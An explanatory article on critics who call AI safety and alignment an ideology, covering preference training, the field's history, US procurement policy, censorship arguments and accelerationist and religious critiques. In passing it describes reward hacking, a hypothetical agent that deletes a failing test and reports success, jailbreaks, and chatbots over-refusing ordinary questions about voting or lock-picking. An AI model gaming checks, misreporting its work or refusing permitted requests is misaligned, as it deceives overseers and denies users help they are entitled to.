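# The claim that AI safety and AI alignment are ideology: critics, replies and evidence

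## What AI safety is and what it means to call it ideology

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. In public debate, the term mostly refers to preventing large-scale harm, such as attacks with biological weapons that an AI helped design, or AI systems escaping human control. People who work in the area usually describe it as a technical field that includes some policy work. Critics from several political camps, who agree on little else, call it an ideology, or a new name for censorship, environmentalism, effective altruism, eugenics or apocalyptic religion. For years the dispute was among academics and technologists, but in September 2026 it reached the White House, with effective altruism among the targets.

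### Safety, alignment and ethics

AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to act in line with "human intentions, values, or norms", which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A chatbot that does exactly what its developer wants but little that its users want could therefore be called aligned or misaligned, depending on whose intentions count.

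AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The field has its own conferences, including FAccT and AIES, which have both run since 2018 (see the critical essay *AI Safety*, 2024). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers often attribute AI failures to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a social system reproducing old inequities at scale. If a hiring program marks women down, a safety researcher might ask what the objective left out, while an ethics researcher would more likely ask whose hiring records were used to build the program and who is accountable to the women.

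Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They concede that many researchers use a narrower one, limited to catastrophes from future systems. The boundary affects whom politicians treat as experts, and it has shifted. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In 2026, Bengio and his co-writers dropped all four to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

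Much published AI safety research is more mundane than the public argument suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels or corrupted inputs that make programs misclassify things. This is partly because the review searched for AI papers with words like "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and left out web forums, where much of the discussion happens. A critic could fairly reply that the review measured the engineering and missed the ideology, but an account of AI safety that omits the engineering leaves out a large body of work.

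### How preference training works

Several critics focus on a method called preference training. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. If someone asks it a question at that stage, it may answer and then continue with unrelated scraps of web text. Developers therefore use preference training, which adjusts the model according to human or AI judgements of which answers are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

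In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two answers to someone who writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other sympathises, suggests one practice run and a couple of points to get across, and tells them to rest. Suppose a paid worker, called a labeller, picks the warmer answer. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer.

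If the warm answer scores *w* and the blunt one *b*, the usual formula predicts that a labeller will prefer the warm one with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*w*−*b*)). Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labellers' actual choices as well as possible. Then the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. After enough rounds, the chatbot tends to answer nervous people warmly, including those facing job interviews or driving tests that no labeller read about.

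The procedure is the same for a question about abortion or immigration as for the presentation. But in these cases the labeller's choice may reflect a political judgement, and training may spread that judgement to answers nobody checked.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a commercial chatbot's forerunner and were open about whose preferences they used. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, they assigned most comparisons to one contractor each. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences shaped the result as well. They wrote that the model reflected the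 stated preferences of this group "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

They also noticed that, as a side effect, the trained model sometimes hedged at length over simple questions with fairly clear answers. They suspected that this came partly from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, a seemingly harmless rule about tone had changed how the model dealt with facts. Political leanings could enter the same way without anyone intending it, but one has to measure whether they do.

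Preference training is now only one of three methods that Lambert describes for refining a model after its initial training. The others are having the model imitate sample answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an objective check decides whether an answer is correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. A complaint about political taste applies far more to labellers' preferences than to checks on mathematics.

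### From superintelligence to safety institutes

The worry about runaway machines is older than the field of AI safety. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would keep doing so until they far surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed the development of AI. He later came to see an AI much smarter than people as a danger, and around 2005 the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, turned to managing that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI with almost any goal has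 reason to gather resources, because they would help it achieve that goal. A very capable system whose goal leaves out something people need could therefore be deadly without any malice.

Two communities took up AI safety early, the rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalists are an online and Bay Area community around Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, where much early thinking about alignment appeared. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who defines EA as both a research field and a social movement.

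MacAskill also defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists hold this view, though one can give to malaria charities without it. Its appeal comes from the number of people who might live in the future. If that number is a trillion, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million of them in expectation. Such reasoning led some donors to see reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) as good value for money, and effective altruists became early funders of AI safety. The case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on such a large future population, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

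The technical agenda came in 2016, when Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their subject was accidents in machine learning, and they wanted problems ready for experiment. By an accident they meant, in the wording that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) reproduces, a case where a designer had one task in mind and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They picked out five problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

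- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the dirt, an example that *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses.
- **Reward hacking:** it hides the dirt, because its score depends on how much dirt it can see.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner cannot inspect every room, so it has to learn from occasional checks.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into a socket.
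- **Distributional shift:** it learned its job in offices and now has to work in a factory.

One can read this list as ordinary engineering, but Roytburg and Miller read it partly as philosophy expressed in engineering terms. They connect side effects to Bostrom's paperclip problem, in which an imaginary AI turns everything into paperclips because nobody told it to stop. They connect reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. Both readings seem right, which is one reason people still argue about the field's character.

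The field stayed small for some years. In 2021 it still had no conference of its own, and its members met at workshops within larger AI events, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States each set up a safety institute. The summit also led to the international report, whose advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on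 how they would manage the risks of more capable models.

AI safety work has spread beyond the English-speaking countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a set of tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a risk framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, and a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues write in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that AI safety also expanded to include governance research and system safety in response to critics who called it technology-centred and closed to outsiders.

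### Origins, interests and political values

People who call AI safety an ideology may mean where the concern came from, whose interests it serves, or what political values the research contains. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false, but critics often make them together. For example, an essay published in The Conversation before the Bletchley summit argues that many alignment researchers have ties to effective altruists and rationalists, that talk of alignment casts AI companies as guardians against rogue machines even though they build the machines, and that technologists should not be deciding which values count.

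A claim about the origins of AI safety is a claim about intellectual history, and the evidence for it is in early texts, citations, grants and careers. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make such a claim when they use the acronym TESCREAL for seven linked ideologies that they see behind both the pursuit of advanced AI and AI safety. Critics and defenders agree on some of the history. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who want a broader field, accept that the focus on existential risk is closely connected to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is much more hostile, draws on earlier research to describe AI safety as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funders. The disagreement is over what this history implies. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report the standard reply, that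 preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed.

Some critics claim that AI safety serves the interests of AI companies, or of the researchers and nonprofits that work on it. The claim about companies is that warnings about all-powerful AI advertise their product and invite rules that only large companies can afford to follow. That would be regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. The claim about researchers and nonprofits is that they win grants and influence that might have gone to people studying present harms. Relevant evidence includes lobbying records, budgets, the positions that companies take on particular bills, and who gained once a rule took effect.

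Critics sometimes infer too much from motive alone. The OpenAI contractors preferred the answers of a model trained on human preferences, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to pay for that research, but by the team's own measurements, the trained models also followed instructions more reliably and made things up less often.

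The claim about political values should distinguish moral values from partisan ones. Every safety discipline involves moral judgements, at least about which injuries to prevent first. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in the alignment agenda, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. In AI ethics they find more concern for the people who bear the heaviest burdens now. People can object to either set of priorities, but neither is partisan.

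The stronger, partisan accusation is that the research, or the models that come out of it, systematically favour one side. The best evidence on this comes from asking a model the same political questions before and after preference training, and from reading the instructions that labellers received. Critics on the American right say that such training produces "woke AI", meaning models with progressive values. Critics on the left say that the field ignores race and labour. Both criticisms could be true, since the first is about what chatbots say and the second is about what researchers choose to study.

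### A field, a movement and a campaign

Some of the dispute is about whether AI safety is a research field, a social movement or a political campaign. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject as a field, and AI safety plainly meets that standard. A social movement is a looser body of people who share an aim and try to win others over to it. AI researchers have acted that way for at least a decade. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists open letters, a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which several thousand researchers signed. A political campaign is narrower still and aims for a particular law, ban or election result, usually by a particular date.

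The same people can belong to all of them. Yudkowsky has done research at MIRI and gathered a community around his writing, and by 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public persuasion. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the international report, which makes no policy recommendations, but he also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Someone can think the letter was bad politics and the report is good science, or the reverse. Many people who work on making AI systems safe belong to no movement. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write partly on behalf of such people, who accept neither longtermism nor the predictions of extinction. The public may still think their work is about both.

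## The view that alignment is political censorship

Critics who call alignment censorship argue that if millions of people look things up by asking a handful of chatbots, the developers who decide which answers those chatbots may give have a lot of influence over what people can learn. Many of these critics add that the people deciding come from a narrow political class, and that "alignment" is a flattering name for their preferences. The Trump administration has written a version of this argument into its purchasing rules. Opponents of the administration and some alignment researchers make a different version.

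### From social media to chatbots

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. Much of the essay responds to fears of killer machines and mass unemployment, but Gordon (2023) drew the headline *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* from the part on speech. There Andreessen asks whose values count as "human values". He answers from his experience of social media, where companies set up "trust and safety" teams to deal with abuse, hate speech and falsehoods. He says governments and activists pressed those companies to suppress more and more speech, and then brought the same demands to AI.

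Andreessen accepts that a company can't publish everything, since every country bans some content and almost every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company can remove a slur or a false report that the Pope is dead, agencies and pressure groups will inevitably demand more removals, and the list of banned content will grow. He thinks this will matter more for AI than it did for social media, because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He writes that the people who want such controls belong to the American coastal elites, whose ideology most of the world does not share.

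Andreessen gets the history of the terms wrong. He writes that people worried about extinction say "AI safety", and that "AI alignment" is the newer term of people worried about hate speech and misinformation. But the early alignment writers on LessWrong were worried about extinction. By tying "alignment" to content moderation, he makes two projects with different aims look like one. He is more accurate about the methods, since developers do use preference training both to make a chatbot follow instructions and to make it decline offensive requests.

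The online newsletter The Dossier took the argument further during Donald Trump's second term, in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*. The essay is mainly about Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety. Its writer argues that nobody can measure the company's protections against runaway AI, while anyone can run into its filters by asking about climate, transgender issues or voter ID laws. Anthropic trains its models on written principles, which it calls a constitution, to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", and the writer asks to whom they are harmless. The writer also argues that people who want to stop AI altogether make the rest of the movement look moderate, so controlling what AI may say passes for a compromise. The writer grants that some people in the field sincerely want protection from superintelligence.

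The essay's evidence is weak. It relies on what Elon Musk has called the Caitlyn Jenner test, which asks a chatbot whether it would misgender Jenner, a transgender celebrity, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The writer says the leading chatbots lecture the user instead of answering, but gives no transcripts, model versions or number of attempts, so a reader can't tell how often this happens. A chatbot that did refuse would also be failing by alignment researchers' standards, since hardly anyone who wants a harmless chatbot would want it to allow a nuclear war to avoid misgendering someone. And a single trick question can't show whether chatbots are politically biased overall.

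### How the charge entered American policy

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call transcript, 2025). He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". As an example of overreach, he cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, which he accused of policing "so-called misinformation". He said that stopping a predator from reaching a child online was quite different from keeping an adult from an opinion that officials disliked.

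In the same few minutes of his speech, Vance set safety against opportunity and promised to fight censorship, but he did not call safety research censorship. AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* treated the speech mainly as a rebuke to European regulation. Other politicians soon connected safety and censorship more directly.

Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced that it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for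 censorship and regulation, but kept the centre working on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the safety testing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI safety work was only a cover for policing opinion.

Trump went further on 23 July 2025, when he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In the order, he called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. He cited an unnamed model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures, another that had refused to make images celebrating the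 achievements of white people but had done so for other races, and a chatbot that had failed the misgendering question.

The Viking example matches Google's Gemini, which produced such pictures in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the program to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. A safety researcher would see a badly specified objective, and a critic would reply that somebody had chosen the objective and that the choice was political. Both descriptions fit. The episode is better evidence for the charge than anything in The Dossier's essay, because a company's wish for diversity led its program to contradict plain historical fact.

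Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this last requirement by disclosing documents such as its test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), so the requirement works more like a disclosure rule than a ban.

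The definition of neutrality is still lopsided, because DEI is the only dogma that Trump names. He describes it as including any "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An AI history tutor explaining why American banks once refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods might well use one of those concepts. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that Trump's orders themselves politicise AI and asks what freedom from such dogmas could mean in practice.

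### What became of the order

The White House budget director supplied some of the practical detail that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must at least supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor then pays to remove the system. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

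For some uses an agency can ask for more, such as the results of paired questions on political subjects, in which a tester asks for an argument for a tax cut, then one against it, and compares the answers. It can also ask what kinds of output the vendor restricts through "content moderation and safety filters". That request could cover both a filter that stops a chatbot explaining how to make nerve gas and one that blocks political jokes. Vought did not forbid either kind of filter. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for being lenient about existing contracts.

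The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, then had to turn the principles into contract language. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to its draft, partly over the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The GSA issued a revised clause around the start of October 2026. Agencies could use it immediately, before the formal rulemaking, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

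The GSA had removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause and cut the list of principles. Contractors now had to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, though officials could still ask them for documents and testing methods tied to the principles. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and thought they showed how unworkable the requirement had been.

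The GSA also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. She feared that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the company behind the model. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse than the drafts had, but still left some.

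The Pentagon, which has a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, continued to emphasize the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, reminded the armed services that compliance was mandatory. He sent them template wording for including and enforcing the principles in contracts, which they could adapt to the risk of each purchase. More than a year after Trump signed the order, its practical effect therefore depends partly on which agency is buying.

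### Censorship by states and owners

Some people who distrust Trump also describe alignment as censorship. Mona Wang, who studies digital surveillance and online censorship, and Kerem Göksel, an engineer who works on language models, published *AI Alignment Is Censorship* in the technology magazine Reboot early in his second term. They imagine a chatbot that refuses to answer an urgent question about abortion care, or scolds a parent who wants advice about a queer child. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states or corporations. They think the word "alignment" hides who has the power to suppress content. In their view, research on AI risk focuses on the danger of models or users becoming too powerful, and pays too little attention to the companies that make the models and the governments that pressure those companies.

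One of their examples has no obvious party slant. In the months before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting in the United States, including how to register and where to vote. OpenAI had said it would send people with such questions to an official information site, but it had still decided that ChatGPT should not explain how to vote by post, though it would explain tax law.

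Wang and Göksel also offer a legal explanation for excessive caution, which doesn't assume a progressive agenda. American law largely shields social media companies from liability for what their users post. AI companies argue that their models create content, which helps them against copyright claims but may make them liable for what the models write. That gives them a reason to make their models refuse too much. For example, ChatGPT would refuse to help someone pick a lock when Wang and Göksel were writing, although Instagram users can share diagrams of how to do it.

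Their argument is too broad. They count any technique that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely as censorship, which would include teaching spelling. They also accept that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable", so calling alignment censorship doesn't settle which refusals are wrong. It does draw attention to the companies and states that choose what models refuse.

Sarah Ball of LMU Munich and Phil Hackemann, an independent researcher, presented a more careful version of this view in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes alignment methods as dual-use, like nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs. Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue, but they worry about people who deliberately use its methods to hide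 facts or steer opinion, and they go through the stages at which someone can do so.

The earliest stage is the choice of training text. Developers routinely remove pornography, for example by counting the obscene words on a page. Chinese companies have similarly used keyword lists to remove text that conflicts with "core socialist values". Filtering at this stage is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch, but a model can't easily reproduce material that was left out of its training text. Western models also give somewhat censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the text available for training.

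China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse to answer. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. As a result, Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. An American company can use the same kind of list, with preference training or similar methods, to teach a chatbot to refuse questions about making bombs.

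The easiest controls to apply work while the chatbot is running. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text. Changing a system prompt is even easier, as in the case of Musk's chatbot Grok. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone soon shifted. It also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler.

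Ball and Hackemann treat the South African claims as part of Musk's deliberate effort to fit Grok to his politics. His company, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, so his intention in this case is less certain than they suggest. Either way, changes to a system prompt, which take almost no effort, seem to have altered what a widely used chatbot told people about race and politics.

These cases support the charge that whoever controls a model's training and instructions controls much of what people can learn from it. They give much less support to Andreessen's picture of a progressive coastal elite, since the people in control here are Chinese officials and a billionaire who thinks chatbots are too "woke". Ball and Hackemann also count the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about DEI as an attempt at political influence. Wang and Göksel had predicted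 that the administration would use its legal and economic power to shape chatbots' answers. The July order partly confirms their prediction, though it covers only what the government buys.

### Controlling behaviour and filtering opinion

Alignment researchers can reply that much of their work aims to prevent deception or loss of control, not to decide which opinions a chatbot may express. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program, and the agent, unable to do it, deletes the test that keeps failing and reports success. Training the agent to admit failure doesn't suppress anyone's opinions. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate would both want an agent that is honest and that its owner can switch off. The accidents that Amodei and his colleagues listed in 2016 are also problems of this kind.

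This is a good answer to the claim that alignment as such is censorship. It holds even under Wang and Göksel's definition, because an agent that reports its failures gives people more information than one that hides them.

Refusing to explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a harder case because it withholds information from someone who asked for it, though that information is a set of instructions rather than a viewpoint. Andreessen and Vance both accept restrictions on material that leads directly to serious harm, but object to restrictions on opinion. Ball and Hackemann report a libertarian objection that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for radical pamphlets or dangerous instructions. This comparison is much stronger for lock-picking than for the worst weapons. It is weakest for those weapons because Word only records what its user already knows, while a chatbot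 may supply a step the user was missing.

The reply is weaker on methods, because preference training can discourage a remark about immigration as easily as a lie about a failed test. Better methods can also help censors. When researchers make refusals harder to get around, they hinder a terrorist who wants a weapon, and perhaps also a student in Beijing who wants to read about Tiananmen. Some people see jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's restrictions, as a way to protect freedom, like the virtual private networks people use to get around China's internet controls. China could censor AI without alignment research, and it already keeps Western models out, but the research lets a government censor more precisely, allowing a useful chatbot and removing only the subjects it fears.

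In practice the two aims also overlap. To train a model not to deceive people, somebody has to decide which statements are false, and on vaccines or election fraud that decision divides people along party lines in the United States. Many such questions have well-supported answers, and a model isn't partisan for giving one that a party dislikes. Others mix facts with values, which makes it harder to keep the developer's own judgement out. Trump's order has the same difficulty, because officials can't check whether a model is truth-seeking without some view of what is true. The Dossier's writer wants "truth-seeking AI" too, and a developer would need alignment methods to build it. A model without preference training would not be neutral either, because it would still reflect the slant of its training text.

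The reply therefore leaves open Andreessen's question about whose values count. The company that trains a model to be honest also decides how the model handles abortion and immigration, and outsiders often can't see the policies or data behind either decision. American law may do little about this. Ball and Hackemann write that the Constitution would probably stop the government from dictating a chatbot's answers but might protect a private owner who slants them.

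His slippery slope argument is less convincing, at least as a claim that restrictions will inevitably spread. OpenAI's rule on voting questions shows that they can spread well beyond dangerous material. But they can also shrink when people know about them and have some way to object. The GSA narrowed its clause after companies and campaigners complained, and the British government took bias and free speech out of its institute's remit.

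Ball and Hackemann propose a test for the disputed cases in the middle. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The Tiananmen refusals plainly count as misuse, while a refusal to help with a biological weapon does not, on any ordinary reading. The second condition is vaguer, since almost everything a company does serves its own interests to some degree, but it does cover a secret rule that tilts answers towards the owner's politics.

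Trump's order, Wang and Göksel's essay and the ICML paper all favour some form of disclosure, despite their different politics. But Wang and Göksel point out that retraining a large model costs so much that outsiders can rarely verify what a company claims about its training. Ball and Hackemann therefore want standard tests that work without the developer's help and check for suppressed information and for left-wing, right-wing and authoritarian bias. They also want many competing models, so that people who find out that a chatbot hides something can use another.

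## The view that AI safety continues earlier campaigns against technology

Andreessen's complaint about thought control is part of a broader view, shared by other champions of fast technological progress, that AI safety is the latest in a line of campaigns to hold technology back. Depending on the critic, the earlier campaign is environmentalism, central planning, degrowth (the view that rich countries should produce and consume less) or Luddism, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The investor Peter Thiel pairs AI researchers with the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Donald Trump has compared AI risk with climate change.

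### Techno-optimists and accelerationists

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and against life for six decades under changing names. The names he lists begin with "existential risk" and include "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". He says that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and that many of these ideas come from Communism.

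Andreessen bases his case against central planning on what he calls Hayek's knowledge problem, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, which holds that the information an economy runs on is scattered among buyers and sellers, so a central planner never has enough of it. A regulator who decides which AI systems may exist would presumably face the same problem. Andreessen also expects AI to find cures for common causes of death, so he calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder".

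Andreessen's manifesto lists the campaigns without tracing how one led to the next. It puts AI ethics and existential risk side by side, although the people who work on them often disagree.

He ends with a list of "patron saints", headed by Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a Twitter user. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos had announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and the name plays on effective altruism. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* introduces Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google X.

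That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the thermodynamic claim that matter good at capturing and using up energy tends to persist and copy itself, and they think life began this way. Intelligence helps living things find more energy. Jezos and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to whoever makes good use of them. They want to speed the whole process up.

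Jezos and bayeslord base their argument against regulation on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Suppose all the firms in an industry start out the same size, and half grow by 2 per cent a year and half by 8 per cent, so that average growth is 5 per cent. After ten years the faster firms make up about 64 per cent of the industry, and average growth has risen to about 5.8 per cent. If a regulator had held every firm to 5 per cent, the average would have stayed there. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that over-regulation slows progress by suppressing variation, and they contrast their view with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) They add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that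 a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt.

The argument works as long as failures stay small. In the example, other firms can carry on after one goes bankrupt, but AI safety researchers worry about a failure that nobody survives. What physics favours is also not always what people should want. Jezos and bayeslord aim to follow the "will of the universe", and a reader replied under their post with the example of a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because her nutrients belong back in the ecosystem. The disagreement may go deeper than regulation. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars, so he might see progress in some outcomes that a safety researcher would call catastrophic.

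### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes a religious version of the charge. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the biblical enemy of Christ whose rise begins the end of the world. Several news organisations obtained recordings or transcripts. SpaceDaily and Gizmodo both quote him saying in the opening lecture that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Thunberg and Yudkowsky. *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, which also had the recordings, says that in the second lecture he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as examples of the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who argue for a world government to stop science.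 The pairing is well attested, but Thiel was describing a type of person and did not say that Thunberg or Yudkowsky was the Antichrist.

Thiel thinks the Antichrist will win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He expects frightened people to then accept a world government. He already sees parts of one in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complained in the lectures that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money".

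Peter Thiel repeated his lectures on the Antichrist in Rome in March 2026, where Italian politicians called his ideas scandalous, according to Bove (2026) in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*. That summer he and Sam Wolfe published an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in the religious journal First Things (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes their Antichrist as a kindly administrator who cites existential risk to justify uniform rules everywhere. In the essay's account, climate activists and AI safety researchers help him without knowing it.

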